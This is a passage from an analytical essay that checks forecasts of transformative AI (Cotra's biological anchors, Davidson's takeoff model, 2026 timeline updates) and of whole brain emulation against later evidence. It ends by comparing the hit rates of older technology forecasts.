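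The most useful exchange took place in the comments on Yudkowsky's dialogue. Mark Xu defended the conversion between old and new methods. He argued that if transformative AI would take some amount of computation with 2020 algorithms, and the efficiency of each later year's algorithms relative to 2020's grows smoothly, a forecaster can extrapolate that ratio without knowing what the new algorithms will be. Vanessa Kosoy questioned whether the ratio exists. If 2020 algorithms stop improving beyond a certain scale, no realistic amount of computation would let them match a later method, and "2020-equivalent FLOP" would be meaningless. Xu admitted that the starting estimate might be wrong in the same way as an estimate of the "1950-watt-equivalent" needed for AI. Kokotajlo thought that 10^35 FLOP would probably be enough even with 2020 methods, in which case the quantity does exist.

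So far, the evidence has favoured Xu on the ratio. Researchers have been able to measure how much computation new algorithms save, and larger training runs have kept producing better models. Kosoy's doubt about the starting point remains unresolved, because testing it would require training a model with 2020 algorithms and 10^35 FLOP, which nobody will do.

### How the forecast changed

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median from 2050 to about 2040. She gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her main reason was that she now thought a less capable model would be enough. In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do almost any job a remote worker can do, including scientific research. By 2022 she thought a model that automated most of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems would quickly bring about everything else. Such a model might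 not need to learn new skills efficiently, so she considered short horizons more likely than before.

The same summer, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, predicted some of the same trends. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) reports the result of putting their answers into Cotra's model without changing her thresholds. The median date moved from 2050 to about 2090. The superforecasters expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost only $35 million, with spending then doubling every 8.4 years. Actual spending had passed their 2024 figure by the time Hadshar wrote. They did better than Cotra on algorithms, expecting the compute requirement to halve every 1.6 years, although their question was about recognising images.

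In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, extended Cotra's model in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. Cotra's model treats AI as either transformative or not, while in Davidson's, AI gradually takes over the economy's tasks, including AI research, so progress speeds up before AI can do everything. Astral Codex Ten reports that he expected AI to take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. His median forecast for AGI was 2043.

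John Crox graded Davidson's model in 2025 against measurements by Epoch AI. According to Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in February 2026, Cotra and Davidson were quite close on spending and the price of computation, but they left out the growing length of training runs. Their big mistake was about algorithms. Cotra had admitted that, of her model's four main components, she had spent the least time on that one.

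Alexander drew a mostly encouraging lesson from this, because with one or two growth rates corrected, the model would have given in 2020 the timelines that many people held in 2026. He thought Cotra was right that progress would be smooth and measurable, and that Yudkowsky was wrong to expect a new kind of method to upset the calculation. But he credited Yudkowsky with the better conclusion. Yudkowsky had argued that AI would come before 2050, either because existing methods worked sooner than Cotra expected or because somebody replaced them, and Alexander thought the first was turning out to be true.

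A rebuttal on LessWrong disputed both points. It argued that a new kind of method had arrived in 2024, when developers began training models to spend much more computation on each answer. Earlier generations had each used about a hundred times as much training compute as the last. GPT-5 probably used no more than about ten times as much as GPT-4, yet progress continued. Alexander knew about the new method but thought the change was too small to count. A commenter on the rebuttal partly agreed with him, because long answers soon cost more than hiring a person. Neither Cotra nor Yudkowsky had said in advance how big a change would settle the matter, so both sides can claim that this one supports their view.

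The rebuttal's other argument is stronger. Averaging several estimates helps when they measure the same thing with random errors. Cotra's anchors are competing theories, and averaging them helps only if the forecaster is good at coming up with theories. Alexander defended the average by noting that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so keeping only the medium-horizon network barely changes the result. The rebuttal compared this to an economist who predicts sensible growth on average because he gives equal chances to the Second Coming and to a visit by generous aliens. The comparison is unfair to the evolution anchor, which at least describes a process that once produced intelligence. But if removing five of the six anchors barely changes the date, those five added little evidence about it.

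### Did the biology or the trend fail?

Cotra underestimated both trends, expecting algorithms to improve about 1.3-fold a year and physical computation to grow about 2.8-fold. The actual figures were 3 and 3.6. Algorithms account for roughly three-quarters of the error on a logarithmic scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. Even the slow end of that interval is faster than Cotra's quickest assumption, a halving every 24 months.

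She had also capped the gains from better algorithms, allowing only a 100-fold improvement by 2100 for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors. At threefold a year, progress would reach that cap in a little over four years. She was cautious because researchers can aim directly at a benchmark but not at transformative AI, so benchmark gains might exaggerate progress towards it, though nobody can check that yet.

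The growth rate matters so much because effective compute has so far to grow, about twelve orders of magnitude according to Alexander. That would take about 22 years at the 3.6-fold a year that Cotra and Davidson expected, and about 12 years at the actual 10.7-fold. The table applies both rates to each of Cotra's medians, starting from GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020.

| Anchor | Date at 3.6-fold a year | Date at 10.7-fold a year |
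|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2028 | 2024 |
| Short-horizon network | 2034 | 2027 |
| Genome | 2038 | 2030 |
| Medium-horizon network | 2040 | 2031 |
| Long-horizon network | 2046 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 2051 | 2037 |

Constant growth is a simplification. Cotra expected growth to slow, so her own dates for the later rows were even later. The faster rate may not last either. Epoch AI judged that training runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be possible by 2030, which would keep physical computation on its recent path until then. After that, developers would need enormous new supplies of power and chips. *Slowdown After 2028* projects that training compute will grow three or four times more slowly once the current build-out ends. The dates after about 2030 in the right-hand column are therefore probably too early.

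It's harder to say whether the biological anchors were wrong. Crox corrected the growth rates in Davidson's model and also lowered its threshold, the compute needed for full automation. The faster growth by itself moved the date from 2040 to late 2034, and the lower threshold moved it the rest of the way to about 2030, though Alexander's retrospective can leave the impression that growth rates account for the whole shift. Crox based the new threshold on his estimate, which he acknowledged was a rough guess, that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do between 1% and 10% of the tasks in AI research. In Davidson's model, that implies that full automation needs about 2 × 10^32 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, whereas Davidson had assumed 10^36. If Crox's estimate is anywhere near right, Davidson's threshold was too high by several orders of magnitude, and Davidson had based it on reasoning much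 like Cotra's.

The horizon multiplier may also have been too pessimistic. Cotra's horizon is how much experience a model needs before its performance can be scored during training. Developers train language models largely on next-token prediction, which has a horizon of about a second, and after some further training on longer problems, those models can do hours of work. That suggests models can learn to do long tasks without a correspondingly long training horizon. Alexander argues that the short-horizon anchor is now ruled out, since models can already do tasks that take people seconds or minutes and AGI hasn't arrived. But he confuses Cotra's horizon with the one used by the research group METR, which measures how long a task takes a person. Also, at the growth rates in the table, nobody will reach the short-horizon anchor's 10^31 FLOP until 2027, so it can hardly have failed already.

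### Could the anchors have failed visibly?

Cotra's six medians run from 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP, and each is uncertain by several orders of magnitude. At the growth rate she assumed, the medians alone span more than twenty years. If transformative AI arrives at any time between now and the middle of the century, some anchor will have been roughly right. The forecast as a whole can still do badly, because it gave specific probabilities. The 2020 model gave only about a 5% chance of arrival by 2028, so an arrival by then would count heavily against it. But people would probably blame the weights or the trends rather than the anchors.

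Other people's results show how little the biology constrained the date. The superforecasters' trends gave 2090 with Cotra's thresholds, and the corrected trends give about 2031 for her most heavily weighted anchor. Kokotajlo recalled going through her spreadsheet at the time, changing each number to what he believed, and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked why, if the same method could yield 2030 or 2050 equally well, people didn't admit that their intuitions came first. Kokotajlo answered that playing with the model had changed his intuitions. Both can be right, since a model can help someone see which assumption drives the answer even if its output is poor evidence for anybody else.

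A similar dispute followed Alexander's retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, where one commenter noted that Cotra's 2022 update made about five changes that shortened her timelines, but none simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress. Her date therefore moved in the right direction, while her estimate of that rate, the number that was most wrong, stayed much the same. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had pointed out a better safeguard in 2022, which was to treat algorithmic progress and the fall in prices as uncertain. Cotra had used single values for both, though she gave the thresholds wide distributions. Making them uncertain too would have given more probability to early dates and made the importance of the algorithm trend much easier to see.

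### The dates in late 2026

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, sharply shortened its timelines in its November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, after shortening them only slightly in its previous update that year. Its authors all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one company. The group's original model set the effective compute required using METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete. It therefore kept Cotra's way of counting progress but based the requirement on the performance of existing AI systems instead of on the brain.

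Cotra's transformative AI, which hasn't arrived, requires a much larger effect on the world than the events in these forecasts. An AI that replaces the best researchers would meet the lower bar she adopted in 2022, but factories, laws and people's habits could delay the larger effect by years.

Current abilities are also uneven. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed half the time on some software tasks that take a person years or even decades. The prediction covered only tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. For AI to succeed 90% of the time, the tasks would have to be much shorter, taking a person hours or days.

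If the AI Futures Project is right and the larger effects follow quickly, effective compute will have been about 10^31 to 10^32 FLOP, which is in the range of Cotra's short-horizon network anchor. She gave that anchor a weight of 20%, though several researchers had told her that learning to predict what comes next might account for most of the training compute. If transformative AI instead takes until the mid-2030s, her favourite anchor could still be about right, and most of the error in her date would come from the trends.

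## Copying the brain: emulation forecasts

Cotra estimated an amount of computation from the brain and left developers to find a design that used it. Whole brain emulation would copy the brain's design too. Scientists would map a brain and simulate its structure and dynamics on a computer closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The emulation should be about as intelligent as the original, even if nobody understood why.

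In a separate argument for human-level AI, Chalmers reasoned that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it before long, and that an emulated brain would be an AI. Emulation looks like the safest way to get from nature to a date, because the working design already exists. If copying a brain is like photocopying a page in a language you can't read, nobody needs a theory of intelligence, and the design lag becomes a list of engineering tasks with costs. According to IEET's *Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap Now Available from FHI* (2008), which announced the best-known plan for emulation, the goal seemed well defined and achievable "by extrapolations of current technology".

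### From dead tissue to a running model

Emulating a brain starts with scanning one to make a connectome, a complete map of its neurons and their connections. Researchers preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron through the images, and people correct its mistakes.

Modellers then have to turn that structure into a working simulation. A connectome shows which neurons connect, but not how much input makes each one fire, how quickly it recovers, or exactly how strongly each synapse affects the next cell. Modellers get these numbers mostly by recording neurons in living animals and adjusting the model until it matches the recordings.

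Finally, a computer has to run the model, and the model needs a body and surroundings, either real or virtual. Eth, Foust and Whale (2013), in *The prospects of whole brain emulation within the next half-century*, treated the body and environment as a separate technology. They saw one of the two biggest uncertainties in tiny probes that would collect data inside living brains. This was a good judgment, since a shortage of such data is now the field's main problem.

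News reports of "simulated brains" often describe only the last of these jobs. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model a simulation if it matches a system's outputs, and an emulation if it does so by reproducing the system's internal causes. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style. Asked about a childhood event that isn't in the diary, it would probably invent a memory, whereas an emulation of the writer would remember the event only if the writer did.

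### The 2008 roadmap

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), which followed a 2007 workshop at Oxford, estimated how much computing power emulating a human brain would take at different levels of detail. It then extrapolated hardware trends to find when a $1 million machine would be fast enough for each level. The last two columns of the table repeat the calculation using the B200 chip's 2025 price and assuming that price falls by 30% a year.

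| Level of detail | What the model tracks | FLOP/s | Roadmap, $1 million | Recent prices, $1 million | Recent prices, $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network | When neurons fire, and the strength of connections | 10^18 | 2019 | 2033 | Already |
| Electrophysiology | Voltages and ion flows in each part of a neuron | 10^22 | 2033 | 2059 | 2040 |
| Metabolome | Also the concentrations of small molecules | 10^25 | 2044 | 2078 | 2059 |
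| Distribution of protein complexes | Also where groups of proteins sit in the cell | 10^30 | 2063 | 2111 | 2091 |

People at the workshop mostly expected the answer to be in the first three rows. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if electrophysiology was enough, people should be able to emulate a human brain before mid-century, and simple mammals a decade or two sooner.

At its chosen price, the roadmap's date for the first row was about 14 years too early. The real error is probably larger, because simulating neurons makes poor use of the matrix circuits that give AI chips their rated speed. But the roadmap assumed a small budget. For governments willing to pay several hundred million dollars, supercomputers reached 10^18 FLOP/s in 2022, three years after the roadmap's date.

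The threshold may also have been too high. In the online version of their report, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a fairly detailed human-scale model, with five compartments per neuron, needs about 10^19 FLOP/s and one to three petabytes of memory. That speed is a thousand times lower than the roadmap's figure for electrophysiology. They warn that a faithful model might need hundreds of compartments per neuron. Still, the largest AI clusters already exceed 10^19 FLOP/s on paper, and moving data between chips is now a bigger obstacle than arithmetic.

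Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) later turned the roadmap into probabilities. Each run of the model sampled a level of detail, centred near detailed electrophysiology, a computer budget of between $1 million and $1 billion, and dates for progress in scanning and neuroscience. Assuming emulation eventually arrives, one version gave a 10% chance of it by 2040 and a 50% chance by 2059. The abstract gives a later year, 2064. This kind of forecast is much better than a single hardware date because it allows for delays in scanning and neuroscience as well as in computing.

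### Markram's ten years

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, was much more optimistic. He led the Blue Brain Project, which began in 2005 and had built a model of about 10,000 neurons from a rat's cortex, the brain's outer layer. At a TED conference in July 2009, he said his team could build a human brain within ten years. The human brain has 86 billion neurons, so the model would have had to grow about fivefold every year.

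In 2013 the European Union launched the Human Brain Project, with a planned budget of about €1 billion. Markram was one of its leaders, and one of its aims was to simulate a whole human brain. The next year, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter attacking its narrow focus and its management. After a mediation, the project removed Markram from its leadership and turned towards building shared tools. It ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million. It did not produce a working copy of a brain, but it did produce a detailed atlas of the human brain and a computing platform that researchers still use.

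In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (2025), Schons credits Blue Brain with useful tools and data but says several of its first goals were harder to reach than expected. The project's largest recent model, from 2024, has 4.2 million neurons, about one for every 20,000 in a human brain. Nobody had a connectome to copy, so the team generated neurons with realistic shapes, connected them where their branches passed close together, and removed connections until the density matched measurements from real tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues report the criticism that the resulting cortex is wired realistically only in a statistical sense. The model's activity resembles a rat's in several experiments, but very different settings can produce similar activity, so the match doesn't show that the mechanisms are right.

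Others reached Markram's neuron count by simplifying much more. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai published a model with 86 billion neurons, which ran on 14,012 graphics chips and was 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain. Schons (2026), in *Building Brains on a Computer*, explains that the team extrapolated all the wiring from an MRI scan of one team member. The scan divided the brain into cubes three millimetres wide, each holding nearly two million neurons on average. The model also has only about 600 synapses per neuron, a fifth to a tenth as many as a real brain. After tuning, it reproduced some of the blood-flow signals seen in brain scans, but it contains none of the scanned person's memories because the MRI did not capture them.

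The biggest animal models aren't copied from a complete map of a brain either. In November 2025, a Japanese and American team announced a model of the whole mouse cortex, with about nine million neurons and 26 billion synapses, but no complete mouse connectome exists.

Markram's forecast was about five years too early if he meant simulating as many neurons as a human brain has. If he meant a model that works like a human brain, the deadline passed seven years ago and such a model is probably still decades away. Hardware wasn't the main reason for the miss, since machines of the size he wanted arrived only a few years late.

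### Forty years without a worm

Nobody has yet built a faithful emulation of the worm *C. elegans*, although it has only about 300 neurons. Biologists published its connectome in 1986, after 15 years of work, and a single computer chip of that decade could have run a simple model of every neuron.

The open-source OpenWorm project has been trying to simulate a worm since 2011. A newer model, BAAIWorm, simulates 136 of the worm's neurons in fine detail and connects them to a virtual body, which wriggles towards food in a realistic zigzag. Its makers could check only five types of neuron against direct electrical recordings and had to infer the settings for the rest. The model doesn't reproduce most of what a worm does, including learning which smells lead to food.

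The worm's wiring predicted its neural signals less well than people had hoped. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which researchers stimulated individual neurons in the worm's head and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often travelled differently than the connectome implied, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they don't touch. As with artificial hearts, a forecaster can easily leave out the surroundings that the visible part of the system depends on.

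Emulating the fruit fly has gone better. Its brain has about 140,000 neurons, and researchers finished a connectome of one female brain in 2024, after 33 person-years of corrections. Philip Shiu and colleagues then modeled over 127,000 of those neurons with a very simple rule, in which each neuron adds up its inputs, slowly leaks charge, and fires when it reaches a threshold. They took the connections from the connectome and used predictions of which neurons excite others and which inhibit them. They fitted only one number, the overall strength of a synapse, by matching how strongly sugar should activate a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts.

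With that single adjustment, the model got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right, mostly about feeding and grooming. This is the best evidence so far that copying structure can produce correct behaviour without a theory of how the whole system works. But the predictions concern circuits that biologists already understood fairly well. The digital neurons don't fire until someone stimulates them, and the model can't simulate flight, courtship or learning.

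Whether a fly brain counts as emulated depends on the definition. In their online version, Zanichelli and colleagues say an emulation must have, at minimum, nearly all the neurons, an accurate connectome, a variety of cell types and realistic timing. The fly model comes close to that. The definition in Schons's guide is much stricter and includes connections that grow and disappear, interacting chemical signals, and a virtual body. Someone could announce a fly emulation under the weaker definition years before anyone meets the stronger one.

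*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the report, identifies a lack of experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms, as the main barrier to brain emulation. Nobody has recorded every neuron in any animal's brain at once. The best recordings cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's neurons, half of a worm's and around 1% of a mouse's. They usually last minutes or hours and are often too slow to catch each time a neuron fires. Zanichelli and colleagues think it will never be possible to record every neuron individually in a human brain.

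Modellers of large brains will therefore have to infer what neurons do from how they look and which molecules they contain, which is an unsolved scientific problem. Emulation needs a very good theory of neurons, even if it does not need a theory of intelligence.

### The price of a connectome

Connectomes are getting cheaper. Schons estimates that the worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron, and that recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron. The summary report projects that the cost will fall to about $1 per neuron by 2030. At that price, a mouse connectome would cost $70 million and a human one $86 billion.

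The historical trend is much slower than the projection. The price of mapping a neuron fell from $16,500 in 1986 to $100 in 2024, or by a factor of ten every 17 years. Mapping a human brain for about a billion dollars would require a price of one cent per neuron, which would take nearly 70 more years to reach at that pace. Even $100 is an optimistic starting point, because mammal neurons are larger and harder to trace than a fly's.

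But the long-run average may be a poor guide, because most of the cost came from correcting traced neurons by hand, and software is taking over that work. In 2023 a report for the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and correcting the traced neurons would cost $7–21 billion. In 2025 Google released PATHFINDER, a program that cuts the human checking by a factor of about 80. If it works that well on a whole brain, correction would cost $90–260 million, about the same as imaging.

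Two other methods could reduce the cost further. Researchers can soak tissue in a gel that swells it up to 20 times, so that synapses become visible under ordinary light microscopes. They can also barcode neurons with different combinations of proteins so that software can tell them apart. Schons thinks these advances together make a mouse connectome possible in about five years for $100 million. That would be a very large fall in three years, and nobody has yet used the methods together on anything close to a whole mouse brain.

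A human brain is more than a thousand times larger than a mouse brain. The largest piece of one imaged at the necessary resolution is about a cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the brain, and its data take up 1.4 petabytes. Researchers had fully checked only 104 of its 16,000 cells when they released the data. At current speeds, imaging a whole human brain in ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes. Schons's simple extrapolation from the mouse puts the cost of the first human connectome at about $100 billion and each later one at tens of billions.

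### How synapses change

A brain rewires itself as it works, so even a perfect connectome would be out of date as soon as the emulation started running. Unlike a photocopy of a page, an emulation must therefore also include the rules by which the brain changes.

Synapses change over several timescales. Within about a second, a busy synapse may run low on the chemicals it releases or start releasing them more easily, and modellers have reasonably good equations for this. Repeated activity can also strengthen or weaken a synapse over minutes and hours, with effects that last much longer. Calcium flows into the receiving cell and triggers chains of reactions that add or remove receptors. Lasting changes also require the cell to switch on genes and make new proteins. Over days and weeks, neurons grow new synapses and lose old ones.

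Under the best-known rule for the middle timescale, a synapse gets stronger if the sending neuron fires a few tens of milliseconds before the receiving one, and weaker if it fires just after. But this rule doesn't predict what happens when neurons fire rapidly or in bursts. Modellers have improved it by tracking calcium or longer sequences of firing. They developed these rules largely from controlled laboratory stimulation, and nobody knows how well they would predict changes in synapses over a week of ordinary life.

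A scan can't supply the missing rule for how synapses change. To learn that rule, researchers need a synapse's state beforehand, the activity at the synapse, and its state afterwards. An electron microscope gives them only one state, because they have to kill and slice the brain to see it and so can't scan it again after it has learned something. That single state is still useful, since researchers have found in mice that a synapse's size predicts its strength.

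Scanning a second animal doesn't solve the problem, because its wiring was different to begin with. Even between genetically identical worms of the same age, as many as 40 to 50% of connections can differ. Microscopes can follow some individual synapses in a living mouse for weeks, but only in small regions near the surface, and they don't show most of the molecules involved.

Researchers could instead grow many batches of neurons in dishes, stimulate them in known ways, and destroy different batches after an hour, a day and a week. This would show how each type of neuron changes on average, assuming that neurons in dishes behave like those in brains. The rules governing these changes are probably much the same from person to person, so scientists might need to work them out only once, but memories and skills depend heavily on each person's own connections.

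Small mistakes in the rules could compound. If an error made synapses 1% stronger every hour, they would be about 11 times as strong after ten days. Real brains have ways of keeping activity stable, and an emulation would need to reproduce those too. Modellers can avoid the problem by fixing the long-term strength of every synapse, as Zanichelli and colleagues do in their estimate of 10^19 FLOP/s. But they acknowledge that such a model couldn't form new memories. It couldn't learn a new job, though it might manage a short conversation.

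### The dates now

In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, said that human brain emulation was probably a few decades away and that fruit fly and zebrafish emulations were possible in three to eight years. Schons gives the same range for small animals, and forecasts a mouse emulation in the 2030s and a human one in the late 2040s. The two forecasts aren't independent, because Schons led the 2025 report and one of its authors works at the institute.

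Schons calls his dates optimistic. He says the mouse emulation could take up to ten years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer, so the human date could slip to the late 2090s. He also expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals, so they wouldn't be copies of anyone in particular.

| Forecast | Date | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom: $1 million computer for a spiking network | 2019 | Early by about 14 years |
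| Sandberg and Bostrom: human emulation, if electrophysiology is enough | Before 2050 | Not yet due |
| Markram: human brain in ten years | 2019 | Early |
| Human Brain Project: simulate a human brain | 2023 | Early, except by neuron count |
| Sandberg: even odds of human emulation, if it ever arrives | 2059 | Not yet due |
| Schons: fly or zebrafish | 2029–2034 | Not yet due |
| Schons: human | Late 2040s | Not yet due |

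If these dates are right, advanced AI will very probably arrive before human brain emulation. The AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. Cotra's 2022 forecast for transformative AI is much more cautious, but even its median of about 2040 is earlier than Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation. AI developers also have far more money than emulation researchers, and they don't need to work out how synapses change because they can choose learning rules that suit their machines.

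AI could bring emulation forward, as it already has by tracing neurons. Schons doubts that it will speed up the whole process as much as people familiar with AI might expect, because so much of the work involves handling tissue. Chemicals take time to soak into a brain, and cultured neurons take months to mature. Any careful team would also test its methods on a mouse before scanning a human brain, because the scan destroys the brain and can't be repeated. A very capable AI might still compress decades of work into a few years, but emulation would then result from advanced AI instead of leading to it.

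### Does emulation set a latest date?

Emulation could still help set a latest date for human-level AI, on the reasoning that people can eventually copy a brain even if every other approach fails. Copying a brain would also take far less computing than rerunning evolution. Running a brain at the metabolome level for a year would take about 3 × 10^32 FLOP, compared with 10^41 for Cotra's evolution anchor. Even the last row of the roadmap table comes to less than a thousandth of the evolution figure.

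To set a true bound, though, the forecaster must choose a level of detail that is certain to be enough, and nobody knows which level is. If recent price trends continue, a billion dollars would buy enough hardware to emulate a brain's electrophysiology in 2040, but adding the distribution of protein complexes would delay that to 2091. A forecaster who picks electrophysiology because workshop participants found it plausible is making a best guess rather than setting a bound. The fly model is mildly encouraging because its very crude neurons predicted a good deal, but it provides little evidence about how much detail learning requires.

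The bound also assumes that a scan can capture everything an accurate model needs. Electron microscopes show the shapes of cells but very few of their molecules. Expanding the tissue lets researchers label about 20 proteins, which might be enough, but Schons says an accurate model might need hundreds of labels. If so, a team could spend tens of billions of dollars on a scan before discovering that it lacked the necessary information.

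Pooling data from many people weakens the argument in another way, because nature's example shows only that individual brains work. A mixture of them might not, just as averaging the teeth of two keys can produce a key that opens neither lock. Brains tolerate more variation than keys do, and a team could use one person's connectome and take only the general rules from others. But a model assembled from several people's wiring is partly a new design, so the existence proof doesn't cover it.

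Brain emulation also depends on funding. According to the summary report, the world has spent about $0.5 billion a year on basic neuroscience over the past two decades, and everyone working specifically on brain emulation could fit in one workshop room. If a human emulation costs $30 billion, it would take sixty years of the entire basic neuroscience budget. Governments and companies could easily find the money, as they have for AI, but forecasters can't be certain they will. The artificial heart programme shows how funding can affect a forecast date.

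With all these allowances, the end of the century is a more defensible latest date than 2050, and even that depends on sustained funding and on synapses following rules that scientists can find. This date is a reasonable answer to someone who thinks machines will never match people, but it doesn't help anyone choose between forecasts of 2027 and 2050, because both fall well before it.

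## Comparison with other technology forecasts

Most of the dates that forecasters based on hearts, cells and brains were wrong, but that only counts against the method if other methods do better. Researchers who have checked old technology forecasts of all kinds report hit rates from 14% to 76%, and much of the difference comes from how they scored the forecasts.

### Four collections of old forecasts

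In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports eight judges' assessments of how those forecasts turned out. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) checks forecasts from many sources to find out which forecasting methods work best. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collects statements about military technology in 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, including a think-tank report and an adventure novel. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) splits the predictions for 2009 in Kurzweil's 1999 book into separate statements for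 volunteers to assess.

In the table, a forecast's horizon is the number of years between making it and the date it names.

| Scored by | Sample | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations, 33 years ahead | Average rating of 2 or better from eight judges, on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Dated technology forecasts | Arrival within 30% of the horizon, early or late | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond that |
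| Kott and Perconti | 81 statements, 20–30 years ahead | Ten army scientists: ready, on sale or in experimental use anywhere by 2020, with part marks | 76% |
| Armstrong and colleagues | 172 statements, ten years ahead | Nine volunteers: true or weakly true by 2011 | 42% |

Kott and Perconti found a much higher success rate for long horizons than Fye and colleagues, largely because their test was easier to pass. Suppose someone predicted in 1996 that a device would exist in 2020, and it went on sale in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count the prediction as entirely right, but Fye and colleagues would count it as wrong because the device arrived 15 years early and they allowed an error of only 30% of the horizon, or about seven years. Kott and Perconti's list also contains pairs of statements that nearly contradict each other, such as that aircraft will carry powerful lasers and that they won't,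 so one of the two had to be roughly right.

None of these rates has a baseline. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, pointed out that nobody polled other experts about Kahn and Wiener's list in 1967, so it's hard to say whether 45% is good. It's clearer that Kahn and Wiener were overconfident, since they wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates.

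The collections agree better on which fields are predictable. Albright's judges rated about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication as correct, and less than about 50% in every other field. Kott and Perconti found an average score of 0.87 for sensing, computing and communication, and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection. Albright suggested that forecasters did better on computers because these were already getting steadily cheaper and better by 1967, which gave them a trend to extend. A forecast about brain-equivalent hardware therefore starts with an advantage over one about an artificial heart, regardless of how much either draws on biology.

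Fye and colleagues also found that quantitative methods were best at predicting when something would happen, while experts were best at predicting whether it would. A forecaster who works from nature tries to predict both, using an organism to judge whether a technology will arrive and a trend to estimate when.

### How forecasts from nature score

Only a few items in these collections have an obvious natural counterpart. Kahn and Wiener expected people to be able to hibernate by 2000, as ground squirrels do, for hours or days in one forecast and for months or years in another. According to Muehlhauser, both were among the four worst-rated forecasts on the list. Of the other two, one concerned nuclear explosives for jobs such as mining and the other concerned cheap defence against missiles, so forecasts with no model in nature could do just as badly. Kott and Perconti's list includes an armoured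 exoskeleton, but they published no score for it.

Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would be combining unused computers on the internet into virtual supercomputers with the brain's hardware capacity. By then the volunteer project Folding@home had passed 10^15 FLOP/s. That is enough by Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's capacity but well short of Kurzweil's own estimate of 2 × 10^16, so whether the prediction came true depends on which estimate is used.

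Armstrong and colleagues also drew a prediction from the philosopher John Searle's 1980 argument that a computer could answer questions in Chinese without understanding the language. The prediction was that if understanding depends on something special about brains, a team that builds AI from brain-like components should be more likely to succeed than one that writes ordinary programs. In 2014, Armstrong and colleagues thought it was too early to judge this prediction. The models that now pass as human run on ordinary digital chips, which is evidence against it, although their neural networks are loosely based on the brain.

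That is too little to compare, so the next table applies Fye and colleagues' 30% rule to ten forecasts from earlier sections. All ten looked at least ten years ahead and drew at least partly on nature. The forecast dates have passed for all but one, and in that case the hardware arrived early. The table uses the final year if the forecaster gave a deadline and the middle of the decade if the forecaster gave a decade.

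| Forecast | Made | Date | Allowed window | Arrived | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing: imitation game | 1950 | 2000 | 1985–2015 | 2014 or 2023 | Depends on the chatbot |
| Borlaug: cereals with nodule bacteria | 1970 | 1990 | 1984–1996 | Not yet | No |
| Moravec: 10^13 operations per second for $10 million | 1988 | 2010 | 2003–2017 | By 2004 | Yes |
| Moravec: the same for $1,000 | 1988 | 2030 | 2017–2043 | About 2018 | Yes |
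| Drexler: molecular assembler | 1995 | 2015 | 2009–2021 | Not yet | No |
| Moravec: 10^14 for $1,000 | 1998 | 2025 | 2017–2033 | 2018–2027 | Yes |
| Moravec: universal robots | 2000 | 2010 | 2007–2013 | Not yet | No |
| Kurzweil: 10^16 for $1,000 | 2005 | 2020 | 2016–2024 | Not yet | No |
| Sandberg and Bostrom: $1 million machine for a spiking network | 2008 | 2019 | 2016–2022 | Not yet | No |
| Markram: human brain | 2009 | 2019 | 2016–2022 | 2024 at the earliest | No |

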